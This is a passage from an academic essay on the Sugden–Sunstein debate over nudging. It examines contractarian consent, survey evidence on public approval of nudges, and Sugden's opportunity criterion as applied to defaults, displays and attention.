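Sunstein rejects Sugden's starting point. Buchanan said of the voluntary exchanges in a market, "That is all there is to it". Sunstein replied that voluntary exchange "cannot be self-justifying" and that what matters most is welfare, the kinds of lives that people are able to have. In *Voluntary Agreements* (2021), he adds that when the parties to a contract lack information or suffer from behavioural biases, there is reason to help them, possibly with mandates and bans. He counts adaptive preferences, which are preferences that people have fitted to their circumstances, among these biases. For example, a tenant who has only ever lived in damp flats may be content to sign the lease for another one.

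Sugden answers that Sunstein is speaking as an observer who judges whether other people's choices deserve respect, and that a contractarian has a different job. He compares the contractarian to a financial adviser helping a 30-year-old choose a pension plan. The adviser can say that a larger pension is better than a smaller one, other things being equal, without knowing whether the client will spend it on a world cruise, dementia care, helping the children to buy homes or a bequest to stray dogs. Those choices may matter a great deal morally, but judging them is not her job. Sugden's opportunity criterion, the principle that it is in a person's interest to have more options rather than fewer, extends this advice to economic policy.

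The comparison explains how someone can give useful advice without a theory of welfare, but it doesn't help the tenant much. A contractarian can warn him about damp he has overlooked, but if he knows about it and doesn't mind, the contractarian has no more to offer, however bad the flat is for his lungs. Sugden accepts this limit. Readers who think the harm to the tenant's lungs is a reason to intervene whatever he says will side with Sunstein, and the addressee argument gives them no reason to change their minds.

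Sunstein's position is less settled than it appears, because he describes the purpose of nudging in two ways in consecutive sentences. He first writes that the lodestar is people's own judgements, then, "to be a bit more specific", that it is welfare, and that people's judgements are a good if imperfect test of it. If welfare is the standard and people's judgements are only evidence of it, a well-informed choice architect could in principle have better evidence than they do. Sugden points out that this would expose Thaler and Sunstein to the charge, which Thaler has emphatically denied, that they think they know what is best for everyone. Sugden suggests reading the first sentence as the rule that architects must follow, and the second as the reason for the rule.

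In *Sugden's community of advantage*, Brennan and Kliemt argue that unless Sugden makes some substantive assumptions, he must either adopt the impartial "view from nowhere" that he rejects or rely on norms of respect between people that are not open to negotiation. An economist might care whether Jane agrees because societies go better when people's agreement is required, which is a planner's reason, or because Jane is entitled to a say, which is a moral principle that no agreement produced. Sugden could reply that he has merely chosen his audience, as the financial adviser has. That reply is coherent, but it makes his argument weaker than it first seems, because the argument then shows only that an economist who addresses Jane cannot recommend the display to her, and other economists are still free to address the director.

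### Other contracts, other answers

Not all contractarians share Sugden's conclusion. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked what principles people would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society, their abilities or their idea of a good life. Qizilbash (2021), in *Informed preference consequentialism, contractarianism and libertarian paternalism*, points out that these people accept some paternalism. Rawls thought it rational for them to protect themselves against their own irrational inclinations by authorizing others to override their wishes when their reason fails. Those others must follow the person's settled preferences where these are known and not irrational, and must otherwise secure what Rawls called primary goods, which are useful whatever one's plan of life. Qizilbash concludes that Sugden's claim that a contractarian cannot be a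 paternalist is true only of Sugden's own kind of contractarian.

It is hard to say how much nudging Rawls's parties would accept. The cases he had in mind included children and people who are mentally disturbed. But he also defined a rational person as one with a coherent set of preferences, and Joe fails that standard whenever someone rearranges the counter. Qizilbash thinks this definition could support a general principle in favour of nudging, but doubts that one can assume agreement to it, partly because surveys of public attitudes to nudges disagree. Rawls also warned that his principles do not license "assaults on one's convictions and character" merely because the victim may consent later. A default insurance plan is much milder than an assault, but the warning suggests that he would not have been satisfied merely because Mary was content with whichever plan her employer had picked.

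Sugden's reply to Rawls follows from his critique of latent preferences. In his view, the parties behind the veil relate to real people as the inner rational agent relates to a psychologically normal human being. A contract between such parties therefore does not show what Jane and Joe would accept. Sugden prefers Buchanan's maxim that "we start from here, and not from some place else".

Guala's *Behavioural Politics* illustrates a difficulty with starting from the status quo through the case of Jack, a car worker who earns about €20,000 a year until his factory moves to Romania. Any contract that Sugden recommends must benefit Jack compared with a baseline, which for Sugden is the status quo. Objectively, Jack now has no income, so a small unemployment benefit would be a gain. But Jack compares the benefit with his old wage, as most people would, and finds it insulting. Guala argues that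 a contractarian who takes people as they are cannot tell Jack that he has chosen the wrong baseline.

In a canteen, too, Jane's consent to how the food is displayed, like her taste in desserts, could depend on which arrangement is already in place. If the cake has always been at the front, she may regard replacing it with fruit as something done to her. If the fruit has been at the front since she joined the firm, she may never have thought about it, and another customer may resent a plan to move it.

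Unlike Sugden, the utilitarian economist John Harsanyi took an impartial view. He imagined people choosing a society with an equal chance of occupying any position in it, and argued that they would pick the one with the highest average welfare. He also held that a person's informed preferences can differ from their actual ones. Harsanyi opposed coercive paternalism except where people would otherwise do themselves "utterly intolerable damage", even though these views seem to support nudging, and he thought life better in a society that leaves people a good deal of free choice. Qizilbash guesses that he would also have resisted widespread nudging, although it coerces nobody, because choice architects are as fallible as everyone else and may be self-interested, and because the standard of perfect choice would justify interfering almost everywhere. If Qizilbash is right, one can oppose nudging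 without being a contractarian, and advising a planner does not automatically lead to nudges.

Guala and Mittone (2015), in *A Political Justification of Nudging*, defend nudges on different grounds. They accept that the architect often cannot identify people's true preferences, but argue that a bias can harm people other than the person who has it. Someone who plans to save and then keeps putting it off may reach old age with no money, and taxpayers may have to support him. Automatic enrolment protects those taxpayers, and to that extent it is not paternalistic.

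Here an economist can easily recommend enrolment to the taxpayers, but a contractarian who recommends it to the reluctant saver would have to show what the saver gets in return, as with the third neighbour and her share of the street lamp. The return could be the safety net itself. If everyone agrees to support those who end up poor, and in exchange everyone accepts a default that makes poverty in old age less likely, the saver may well gain from the bargain as a whole. Sugden already favours universal social insurance against bad luck, so this kind of bargain is compatible with his approach. But it justifies only those nudges that prevent costs to other people, and only in proportion to those costs. To justify the fruit display in the same way, one would have to show that Jane's cake costs other people money.

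### Consenting to a rule in advance

Some theorists suggest that citizens could agree on nudges collectively, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Citizens would discuss their weaknesses, settle on the goals they tend to neglect, and approve rules for nudging themselves towards those goals. Kirchgässner (2015), in *On the justification and possibilities of soft paternalism*, adds that if a majority demands this kind of collective self-binding, a democracy cannot prohibit it.

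Ulysses tied up only himself, but a democratic majority also binds the people who voted against it, and a contractarian has to be able to recommend the rule to them as well. Sugden does not dispute the majority's authority. He says that he is not asking anyone to impose market-friendly policies without democratic approval, and that economists who recommend paternalism also submit their proposals to a democratic process that may reject them. But even if a vote makes a nudge legitimate, the people who were outvoted may not see it as benefiting them.

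Schnellenbach, in *A constitutional economics perspective on soft paternalism*, asks whether individuals have a common interest in giving officials the power to nudge in the first place. People might agree to this general power and still dislike many of its uses. Whether their consent covers those uses depends on why they gave it.

If Jane votes for the rule because she knows that she grabs cake when she sees it and wishes she did not, then, like Ulysses, she has foreseen her own resistance and agreed to have it overcome. Her annoyance at the counter does not cancel that consent. If she votes for it because she thinks other people eat badly, and accepts the fruit display as a minor inconvenience, she has consented for herself but not for those people, who may think they eat perfectly well.

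Jane might also accept the rule as a package, expecting to gain from it on the whole. A driver who stops at a red light on an empty road at three in the morning would rather go through, but she benefits from a system in which drivers do not make their own exceptions. This reasoning is sound when exceptions would spoil the benefit for everybody, but many nudges allow exceptions without that loss. A clinic can send reminders only to the patients who ask for them, and an employer can offer help with saving to those who sign up. Jane has no reason to accept a wider rule when a narrower one would serve the willing just as well. A shared counter is more difficult because it can have only one display at a time. Those who want the fruit in front might have to offer Jane something in return, such as cheaper lunches.

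Brennan and Kliemt distinguish people's preferences as voters from their preferences as buyers in a market, and note that voters often reject the market-friendly rules Sugden recommends. Sugden finds the distinction convincing. He imagines the inhabitants of a small town who would vote to protect its traditional shops but would also do their shopping at a new hypermarket. He says his advice is for people as buyers, because he writes as an economist and not as a political philosopher, and he does not claim that either kind of preference has more authority.

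This is candid, but it weakens his case for refusing to recommend the fruit display. Jane might vote for healthier canteens in the spring and choose cake in the autumn, without making a mistake either time. If neither preference has more authority, neither her vote nor her choice at the counter can overrule the other. A political philosopher addressing Jane as a voter could then recommend the fruit display, even though an economist addressing her as a customer has nothing to recommend.

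## Do surveys show that people consent to being nudged?

In a 2017 reply to Sugden, Sunstein argued that whether people want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles is an empirical question, and that they do, because strong majorities in the United States, Australia and several European countries endorse such nudges. Sugden accepted the polling and conceded that readers could take the title of his paper as a question about political opinions. But he thought Sunstein had overstated the evidence that people want to be nudged themselves, since someone may believe that a nudge is good for other people and put up with it as a minor burden.

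### Which nudges win majorities

*A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?* (Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber, 2017) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in each of eight countries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Russia, South Africa and South Korea. Respondents said whether they approved or disapproved of each of 15 hypothetical government policies. The questions did not use the word "nudge" or measure how strongly people felt.

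Large majorities in every country supported campaigns against childhood obesity and against using a phone while driving. Majorities in every country also supported compulsory food labels, and automatic enrolment with a green energy supplier was popular too. People were much less willing to accept defaults that took their money. In most countries, majorities rejected a default carbon charge of about €10 on plane tickets and a default €50 donation to the Red Cross through the tax return, although anyone could have opted out of either. Strong majorities in China and South Korea approved of both.

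Two of the 15 policies were not nudges. One was a compulsory meat-free day in public canteens, which a majority supported in every country except Japan. The other would require cinemas to show subliminal messages against smoking and overeating. Sunstein and colleagues included it as an example of manipulation and expected people to reject it, but majorities in Australia, Brazil, China and South Africa approved. A high approval rate therefore does not show that respondents care about being able to opt out, or that they would object to being influenced without their knowledge.

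Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser (2018), in *Trusting nudges?*, added new surveys from Belgium, Denmark, Germany, South Korea and the United States, bringing the total to 16 countries and 20,501 respondents. Respondents in most countries approved of most of the nudges, though those in Denmark, Hungary and Japan were more reluctant. Approval was much higher among respondents who trusted public institutions more. For an otherwise average respondent, the estimated chance of approving of the government encouraging green energy defaults rose from about 55 percent at the lowest level of trust to almost 95 percent at the highest. People who trust the government may approve of a policy without asking whether they want it for themselves. Respondents in China may also have said they approved because they felt pressured, even though the survey was anonymous.

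In *American attitudes toward nudges*, Jung and Mellers (2016) let people answer "maybe" as well as yes or no. In a sample of 250 Americans, 58 percent supported putting salads and lower-calorie foods first in school cafeterias, and 25 percent opposed it. For automatic enrolment in a retirement plan, the figures were 54 and 23 percent. Only 33 percent supported making organ donation the default for people who get a driving licence, and 20 percent supported road markings that trick drivers into feeling they are speeding up.

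With another sample of 800, Jung and Mellers paired each of five defaults with information that served the same aim.

| Aim | Information | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a medical plan | 88% for, 5% against | 57% for, 33% against |
| Saving for retirement | 88% for, 6% against | 57% for, 33% against |
| Saving water in hotels | 82% for, 10% against | 61% for, 28% against |
| Paying off credit cards in full | 82% for, 9% against | 41% for, 47% against |
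| Donating organs | 82% for, 10% against | 39% for, 51% against |

The information was more popular every time, by 21 to 43 percentage points. A third of the sample opposed even the retirement default, which a clear majority supported.

### Approving of the aim but not the method

A person who approves of a pension default may be approving of pensions rather than of nudging. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers found that people liked a nudge less when they opposed the policymaker behind it or the political objective it served. According to Jung and Mellers's summary of the results, the differences between political camps disappeared when the description mentioned neither the policymaker nor the objective. The UCLA Anderson Review concludes that people struggle to separate their feelings about nudges as a tool from their feelings about how someone uses them. The researchers advise describing nudges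 in neutral language, the Harvard Kennedy School reports. That would remove a source of bias from a survey, but people who vote for a nudge usually know who proposed it and why.

Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, asked students at six universities in Germany, Israel and the United States to compare two government policies with the same aim, healthier eating. One would require restaurants to list their dishes from most to least healthy, and the other would provide a smartphone app with the nutritional value of every dish. The students chose between them repeatedly, while the researchers varied how well the menu rule would work but not how well the app would.

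The share of students who preferred the app even when the menu rule would help more people ranged from 21 percent in the United States to 37 percent in Germany. Almost half of these students would have given up at least 12 percentage points of effectiveness to get the app. These figures exclude the 14 to 25 percent who had already said the government should not intervene in people's eating habits at all.

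Students objected more to a rule requiring workplace cafeterias to play background music that unconsciously discourages people from eating unhealthy food. Between 55 and 67 percent preferred green labels on the healthy dishes, even if the labels worked less well. At most 4 percent disagreed with the aim of getting people to eat less unhealthy food, so students clearly can share a choice architect's aim and still reject the method. Those who disliked the music also tended to worry more about manipulation. The percentages may differ for the general public, since students are not a representative sample.

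### Nudging "people" and nudging "you"

Approval surveys often don't establish whether respondents are thinking of themselves or of other people. In work cited by Jung and Mellers, Cornwell and Krantz gave Americans the same policies with reasons that referred either to "people" or to "you". For example, a higher fuel price would lead either "people" or "you" to drive less. Support was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when the reason referred to "you", apparently because respondents doubted that the policy would work on them. On average, even those who read "you" said they had thought more about people in general than about themselves. Many of the policies were taxes or penalties, though, so the result is not specifically about nudges.

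Jung and Mellers varied the descriptions of their own nudges in a similar way and found no overall difference in support. Sunstein takes this as evidence that people would like to be nudged themselves. Sugden objects that every version described a policy that would apply to everybody. An employee who reads that "you" will be in the pension plan unless you opt out can work out that her colleagues will be too, and may support the plan for their sake.

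A more direct test is to ask the people whose habits the nudge is meant to change. In the 2018 surveys by Sunstein and colleagues, smokers were less supportive of campaigns against smoking, frequent meat eaters were less supportive of meat-free days, and frequent drinkers were less supportive of nudges in general. The researchers conclude that people do not want to be nudged to stop doing something they like.

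But the differences were small. Smoking was associated with about 3 percentage points less approval of government campaigns. A German survey about food defaults found even smaller differences. Its first author, Simone Wahnschafft, says in SciTechDaily that whether a default would affect people's own behaviour made little difference to their support. Respondents cared more about whether it intruded on free choice and whether it would work.

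### Would Jane call it a mistake?

People can approve of a nudge without thinking that they are making an error, so approval surveys do not show how many people acknowledge the errors that nudges are meant to correct. Sugden explores this question with an imaginary questionnaire that asks a woman named Jane which of eight statements about why she chooses cake fits her best.

| Jane's reason | What a psychologist might suspect |
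|---|---|
| I always resolve not to have cake, but I can't resist it when I see it | Weak self-control |
| I love rich food, and living to a great age doesn't appeal to me | Failure to imagine being old |
| I'll eat better in a few years | Procrastination, or misjudging her future self |
| The experts are unrealistic, and most people I know eat as badly as I do | Copying others, or choosing a flattering comparison |
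| My grandparents were thin and died young, so I probably will too | Giving personal experience too much weight |
| My grandparents were fat and lived long, so I probably will too | Giving personal experience too much weight |
| Expert advice is always changing | Adjusting her beliefs to suit her tastes |
| I put on weight whatever I eat | Self-deception about how much she eats |

Sugden expects the objection that he has made the first of the eight reasons unattractive by wording only that one as a confession. He therefore offers a milder version, in which Jane has resolved not to eat cake very often but has it when she is in the mood, because she doesn't believe in being obsessive about her resolutions. Jane might call this spontaneity, though an observer might call it disguised weakness of will. Sugden guesses that few people would blame their self-control and that the other reasons would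 be more common, but he has no answers to support this because the questionnaire is a thought experiment.

Sunstein surveyed about 200 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He told them that many people believe they have a self-control issue, "whether large or small", and may eat, smoke or drink too much or save too little. He then asked, "Do you believe that you have any issue of self-control?" Seventy percent agreed (55 percent somewhat and 15 percent strongly), 22 percent disagreed and 8 percent were neutral. Sunstein calls this a preliminary test, and also points to the popularity of programmes that help people give up tobacco and alcohol.

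Sugden has two objections to the wording of Sunstein's question. First, it covers any issue, large or small, in any part of life, so it is very easy to agree with. Second, its opening words, "Many people believe", are themselves a nudge, because they imply that the admission is normal. Sunstein's own examples of nudges include a university that gets a student to drink less by informing her that most students drink little. A further problem is that Jane might agree with Sunstein's question because she spends too much on clothes, and still see nothing wrong with what she eats for lunch.

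Sugden would rather count how many people use tools that exist only to restrain themselves, such as the gambling websites' panic button. If nobody at the British betting firm locked an account twice, its 3,000 or so locks a week would come to 156,000 accounts a year, or about 6 percent of its 2.7 million users. The true share is probably lower, because some customers surely lock their accounts again when the fixed period ends. Even 6 percent is far below Sunstein's 70 percent, but it is the share of customers who act on a gambling problem at one firm, while Sunstein's figure is the share of people who admit to any problem at all.

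Counting the people who sign up for help would also miss people like Edna, the professor who never got round to joining her pension plan, even though she acknowledges her error. A fairer test would be to offer her help directly and require her to accept or decline.

### What would count as consent?

Suppose 70 percent of the staff at Jane's firm say in a survey that they approve of putting the fruit at the front of the canteen. Some may approve of it for other people, because they think their colleagues eat badly. Their opinion about what is good for their colleagues does not help an economist who has to recommend the display to those colleagues. Others may approve of it for themselves, which is closer to consent, but they may have misunderstood the policy or not know what it costs. Sunstein and colleagues themselves expect support for green energy defaults to fall if people learn that green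 energy is more expensive.

The 70 percent are also a majority, which in a democracy may give a government the authority to act. Sunstein and colleagues tell officials that most citizens are offering "an enthusiastic permission slip", at least for nudges with legitimate aims that fit people's values and interests. They add that a popular nudge may still do little good and considerable harm. But a contractarian must also address the other 30 percent, who have not given permission just because the majority has.

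A contractarian needs each person's informed agreement to a particular nudge. Sunstein could say that people give it by not opting out. But more than a third of the employees in Goldin and Reck's pension records followed whichever default the company set, so their staying in the plan did not show that they had agreed to it.

Another experiment by Arad and Rubinstein comes closer. They asked the students to imagine a job where employees could put up to 8 percent of their salary into a savings account with an attractive interest rate, but could not withdraw the money for ten years. Some students decided whether to join an arrangement that would deduct 8 percent every month until they cancelled it. Others were told that the government had required employers to enrol everyone in this arrangement, and they decided whether to cancel. All the students also said how they felt about the government's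 policy.

| | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would join if free to choose | 74% | 79% | 78% |
| Would stay in if the government's policy enrolled them | 42–55% | 68–70% | 60–65% |
| Of those who would join, share who dislike the government's policy | 59% | 26% | 42% |

About three quarters of the students chose an arrangement that would keep them saving by default, and so agreed to be nudged. An economist could therefore recommend the arrangement to them. But many of the same students objected to the government imposing it, so agreeing to the arrangement did not mean agreeing to the policy. Real employees can forget to opt out, whereas these students had to give an answer, so the second row does not mean that automatic enrolment reduces saving in practice.

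In *Do People Like Financial Nudges?*, van den Akker and Sunstein (2025) surveyed 2,100 Australians about 36 hypothetical financial interventions. They asked respondents whether they approved of an intervention and, separately, how likely they would be to use it. They also varied whether the description explained how the intervention worked. This design helps to separate approval from consent, but saying that one would use an intervention is not the same as signing up for it.

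A study of consent would have to make people a real offer. For a pension default, an employer could do it in four steps:

1. Tell each employee what the default would do, what it would cost her, how much it usually changes people's saving, and who proposed it.
2. Ask whether she thinks she saves too little by her own standards, and whether she wants help with it.
3. Let her choose between the default, information alone and no help, with nothing preselected, and put her choice into effect.
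4. Repeat the offer some weeks later in different words.

The last step matters because people's consent can depend on how an option is presented. *Trusting nudges?* describes a study by Davidai and Shafir in which people preferred educational nudges to other kinds when they compared them side by side, but endorsed them about equally when they judged each separately. If Edna accepts the pension default both times, the employer has good evidence that she agrees to it. If she accepts it only when the offer stresses poverty in old age, her consent is no more settled than Thomas's consent to his operation.

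An employer who ran this study would have a list of the people who wanted to be enrolled, so she would no longer need to enrol everyone automatically. A canteen director, whose customers share one counter, could at least use a similar list to see which of them she still had to persuade or compensate.

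## Does a nudge reduce anyone's opportunity?

Sugden's opportunity criterion favours more options over fewer, so it seems an odd basis for objecting to nudges, which leave every option open. When Carolyn moves the carrot sticks to eye level, the French fries are still available at the same price. Thaler and Sunstein can therefore reply that, by Sugden's criterion, nudges don't reduce anyone's opportunity.

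### What the criterion compares

In *The opportunity criterion*, Sugden (2004) proposed the principle to defend consumer sovereignty, the idea that production should follow what consumers want, without assuming that their wants are coherent. In its simplest form, the principle counts opportunity set A as at least as good as set B if A contains everything in B, and as better if A also contains something that B lacks. A canteen with cake, fruit and soup is therefore better for Joe than one with only fruit and soup, whatever he feels like eating. But if one canteen has cake and soup and another has fruit and soup, neither set contains the other, so the criterion does not rank them.

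Because the comparison does not refer to preferences, it works equally well for people whose preferences change with the display. Thoma (2020) describes the criterion as a measure of welfare, but Sugden himself treats opportunity as the menu from which people choose how to pursue whatever matters to them, not as an ingredient of welfare.

### An impulse worth being able to satisfy

Sugden uses a story about himself to explain why anybody should value a larger menu if a trivial cue can determine what they pick from it. On a hot day he goes into a shop for a newspaper and passes a cabinet of chilled drinks, all of them sweet. He is thirsty, but he normally dislikes sweet drinks. Neither feeling is clearly stronger, and in the end he buys a drink. Suppose that marketing experts know, though he doesn't, that people like him buy when the cans are at this height and walk past when they are on a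 lower shelf.

His preference for the drink is unstable, and he may even suspect this, but he is still glad that he could buy it. Unlike the preference, that judgement holds up when he reflects on it. A critic might object that satisfying a desire matters only if there is some reason for the desire. Sugden replies that a contractarian asks only whether people plausibly value something and whether that value can be stated coherently, not whether they can justify it. He thinks many people value being able to satisfy their desires as they arise, and feel no need for a further reason.

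He tests the idea on a case where a change of mind costs money. A man can buy a lottery ticket for £11 that gives him a 1 in 100 chance of £1,000, and can later sell it back for £9. People tend to take more risks when they are unhappy, and this man values the ticket at more than £11 when he is unhappy and less than £9 when he is happy. Each mood is equally likely at each stage, and he cannot predict which he will be in. If he starts out unhappy, he buys the ticket, and half the time he then cheers up and sells it at a £2 loss.

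A planner could prevent the loss by banning either the purchase or the resale. Economists often model such a person as two selves, each of whom would like to restrict the other. No weighted sum of their preferences favours leaving the man free to do both. Sugden prefers to treat him as one continuing person, who wanted the ticket when he bought it and wanted the cash when he sold it. He can admit that he sold the ticket for less than he paid and still regard both decisions as his own.

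Sugden makes this precise by extending the criterion. One option dominates another if the person would rank it at least as high under every preference he might come to have. One set is at least as good as a second if, for each option in the second, the first contains one that matches or dominates it. Never buying the ticket dominates buying and reselling it, because nobody wants to be £2 poorer. But once the man owns the ticket, keeping it does not dominate selling it, since in a happy mood he would rather have the £9. A ban on resale would therefore deprive him of a valuable option.

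If the man had the same chance every week, he would lose about £26 a year on average, and some readers will find it hard to accept that this loss would not count as a reason to restrict him.

### The same dishes in a different order

In the newspaper shop, only removing the drinks would have reduced Sugden's opportunity. Moving them to a lower shelf would have changed what he bought, but he could still have bought the same things. The same is true of two canteens that serve identical dishes at identical prices, one with the fruit in front and the other with the cake. Each canteen offers everything the other does, so the criterion ranks them equally. It gives the director no reason to prefer or avoid the healthier display, or one designed to sell the most profitable dish.

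Sugden (2018), in *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship*, accepts this for commercial nudges. Thaler and Sunstein describe travellers at O'Hare Airport in Chicago who head for a fruit and yoghurt stand but change their minds when they smell cinnamon buns from the stall opposite. They present this as a market exploiting temptation. Sugden calls the smell "just a nudge", objectionable only if the travellers' true preferences are the ones they had when they planned their snack.

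He compares the bun seller to a seaside café owner who reads a sunny forecast on Friday and orders extra crab. She expects people to come on impulse, including some who, like Sugden in the story, are still planning to spend Saturday weeding the flower beds. She is preparing to satisfy a preference he does not yet have, and he is glad she did when he gets his crab sandwich.

If the smell of buns does not reduce a traveller's opportunity, a fruit display in a canteen does not reduce a customer's, and the objection to the display must come from the contractarian premise that an economist has to be able to recommend it to Jane herself. He cannot do so, because the display gives her no new options and he cannot appeal to her latent preferences. A planner's adviser could agree that the displays offer equal opportunity and still reach the opposite conclusion, that the director may as well choose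 the healthier one because it removes nobody's options.

The criterion is therefore compatible with both positions. It also gives Jane no grounds for demanding that the cake go back to the front.

A successful nudge might reduce Jane's opportunity indirectly. If her colleagues choose fruit over cake and cake sales collapse, the canteen may stop baking it, leaving her with fewer options. But Sugden argues that in any market, people's opportunities expand and contract with what others choose to buy. Jane would also lose the cake if her colleagues simply stopped liking it. To object to her loss in one case and accept it in the other, he would need a reason other than the number of options she has left.

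### What it costs to leave a default

Defaults differ from displays because leaving a default usually takes some effort, such as filling in a form. This effort matters because an opportunity set includes what a person must do to obtain each option. Suppose an employee can have a pension, *a*, or do without one, *b*. She gets the default without effort, and switching takes effort *k*, say ten minutes of paperwork.

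- With *a* as the default, her set is {*a*, *b* at cost *k*}.
- With *b* as the default, her set is {*a* at cost *k*, *b*}.

With automatic enrolment, getting the pension takes ten minutes less and going without it takes ten minutes more. Neither the old opportunity set nor the new one contains the other, and neither dominates unless everyone would always prefer the same option. By the opportunity criterion, such a change is therefore neither an improvement nor a loss, even though far more employees had a pension after the switch that Goldin and Reck studied.

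Active choice, in which there is no default and the employee must state what she wants, gives her a worse opportunity set than either default if stating a choice also has cost *k*. Her set is then {*a* at cost *k*, *b* at cost *k*}. Simple containment cannot rank this set against the others, because a pension she gets automatically and one that takes ten minutes to get are different items, but Sugden's dominance rule can. With *a* as the default, she can have *a* without the cost, which is at least as good as having it at cost *k*, and she can still have *b* at cost *k*. The same reasoning applies with *b* as the default.

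The result changes if stating a choice is easier than leaving a default.

| Cost of stating a choice | Active choice compared with either default |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Better |
| More than nothing but less than *k* | Not ranked |
| *k* or more | Worse |

These consequences follow from the definitions, so no evidence about pensions could overturn them. Which row applies depends on practical details. Ticking a box on the day one joins a firm probably takes less effort than finding the right form a year later, and if so, the criterion does not rank active choice against a default.

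By the same reasoning, some choice architecture does reduce opportunity. A subscription that takes an hour to cancel offers less opportunity than an otherwise identical one that takes a minute, although nobody has removed an option. Even Thaler and Sunstein's relocated desserts reduce opportunity if diners have to get up again to fetch one and nothing else becomes easier to reach. But the reduction is very small, so anyone who objects strongly to the relocation is unlikely to be objecting to the extra walk.

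### Options that nobody notices

The attention needed to use an option is harder to measure than ten minutes of paperwork, and it may matter more. An employee who does not know that she can leave the pension plan formally has the option, but she has to discover it before she can use it. If that would take her an afternoon, one could reasonably add the afternoon to the time it takes to leave. An insurance clause on page 40 also takes more effort to use than one on the first page.

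On this view, a display can affect opportunity. Putting the fruit in front makes it easier to notice and the cake slightly harder. The two canteens therefore no longer offer equal opportunity, but, as with the two pension defaults, neither set of options is better than the other. A change is a clear gain only if it saves attention without making anything else harder to find. Shortening a 40-page contract to four pages without altering its terms would qualify.

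This makes the criterion more realistic but much harder to apply. The effort needed to notice the cake differs between Jane, who looks for it, and a visitor who takes the first thing he sees. To account for this effort, an economist would have to know how each customer's attention works, and Sugden's critique of nudging rests partly on doubts that planners can know such things. But if the criterion ignores attention, an option hidden where almost nobody will find it counts as much as one in plain view.

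Limited attention also creates a problem for the principle that more options are better, because each extra option makes the others harder to find. In an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, shoppers who could sample 24 jams were less likely to buy one than shoppers who could sample six. Sugden, in *Opportunity and preference learning*, a 2015 exchange with Christian Schubert, replies that later research has not replicated the result, and that Wal-Mart and Amazon have succeeded by offering enormous ranges. The failure to replicate is a good reason to doubt that large ranges generally put people off. Amazon is a less convincing example, because its range would be of little use without search and rankings.

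### People who want fewer options

Schubert's own article, *Opportunity and preference learning* (2015), raises a different objection. Sugden's ideal is a responsible person who accepts whatever preferences she comes to have as her own, and therefore never wants to restrict what she can do later. Schubert doubts that real people would take her as a role model, because many want to change and may have to constrain themselves to do so. He would rather judge institutions by whether they let people try out and learn new preferences.

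Sugden answers that people can accept their future preferences without leaving them to chance, since they can cultivate a taste now and act on it later. As for learning, he asks the reader to imagine choosing where to do the weekly shopping. One option is a well-stocked supermarket, and the other is a niche shop that sells only a few esoteric products the reader has never tried. Most people would choose the supermarket, because they mainly want what they already like, and it offers some novelties anyway. This is a good reply to the suggestion that learning should replace opportunity as the standard, though it does not show that learning is unimportant.

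Self-constraint is a more serious difficulty for the opportunity criterion. In Sugden's formal analysis, a chance to restrict one's own future options has no value, because restrictions never improve a person's opportunities. The criterion therefore cannot explain why a gambling website's panic button benefits the people who choose to press it.

Markets may not satisfy such wishes reliably either. Sugden points out that if some people will pay to be tied up, others will pay to be untied, and a competitive market will supply both. A gambler who has locked one account can open another with a rival firm. Some constraints work only if the law forbids certain voluntary transactions. Sugden has said he might support laws that stop people from making decisions with serious long-term consequences while they are drunk.

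Sugden regards these cases as exceptions, and complains that critics give them far more attention than the much more common cases of people who are inconsistent and have no wish to be constrained. But he concedes that the criterion may need amending before everyone could accept it for problems of self-constraint. In his later reply to critics of *The Community of Advantage*, he also admits that the book contains little about self-control problems that people acknowledge in themselves, beyond "a perhaps too casual scepticism" about how common they are. In another version of his hypermarket example, the townspeople wish they could stay away from the new shop but cannot resist its low prices and wide range.

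If such people are common, the criterion is a worse guide to people's interests than Sugden supposed. This does not show that nudges are better, because a display that leaves the cake on the counter only slightly helps someone who wants it out of reach, and people who want a nudge can ask for one.

### The sense of being in charge

Dold and Rizzo (2021), in *The limits of opportunity-only*, argue that people care about how many options they have and also about their sense of agency, the feeling that they are competent and in control of their choices. More options can weaken this feeling. People choose the first items on a list more often than later ones, and adding an option that is plainly worse than an existing one can make the existing one look more attractive. An insurer that wants to sell its Gold plan, for instance, might add a plan with the same premium and slightly less cover.

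Mary would have more opportunity than before by simple containment, and the same amount by the dominance rule. Dold and Rizzo would say she may have lost something if she later realizes how the extra plan influenced her. They think a person who cares about agency could rank a small set of options above a much larger set that contains it, which the opportunity criterion rules out. But they agree with Sugden that choice overload may not be a severe problem in practice. *Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient, because people also need the capabilities to act as agents.

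Sugden agrees that a sense of agency contributes to most people's well-being, but he says that health does too, and that his book did not need to give advice about either. People can take both into account when they choose, for example by turning down a better-paid job for one with more interesting challenges. He also denies that acting on a context-dependent preference shows a lack of autonomy, because he takes autonomy to be simply a person's own sense of being in control. Dold and Rizzo looked for the source of the disagreement and found an interview in which Sugden said, "I've never felt this desire to change myself", and added that he guessed most people were like him.

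His answer works for the two jobs, because the applicant can compare them and pick the one that suits her. It works less well for the insurer's extra plan. Mary can choose any plan on the list, but nobody has offered her a choice between the list with the extra plan and the list without it. She could go to another insurer if one has a plainer list. Jane, whose employer runs the only canteen in the building, has no such alternative.

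Sugden also concedes that his book does not consider whether one person's opportunities can directly affect another's sense of agency. The hypermarket might change its customers' tastes, and those tastes might then spread to neighbours who never shop there.

The disagreement also affects the comparison between defaults and active choice. The proof that a default is better treats the effort of deciding as purely a burden. Dold and Rizzo follow the psychologist William James in thinking that choice without a sense of effort tends to become mechanical. If an employee would rather spend ten minutes deciding about her pension than receive it without a decision, getting the pension by default no longer dominates getting it after ten minutes of deciding, and the proof fails.

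## Do nudges treat citizens as objects of management?

People can keep every option, and even feel in control, and still resent how someone has treated them. Gingerich (2015), in *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*, notes that some philosophers dislike the relationship that nudges create between a government and its citizens, while others worry about how nudges affect people's ability to deliberate. The objection to the relationship should be divided further into one about condescension and one about power, because an official can condescend to people without having much power over them, and vice versa.

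### Condescension

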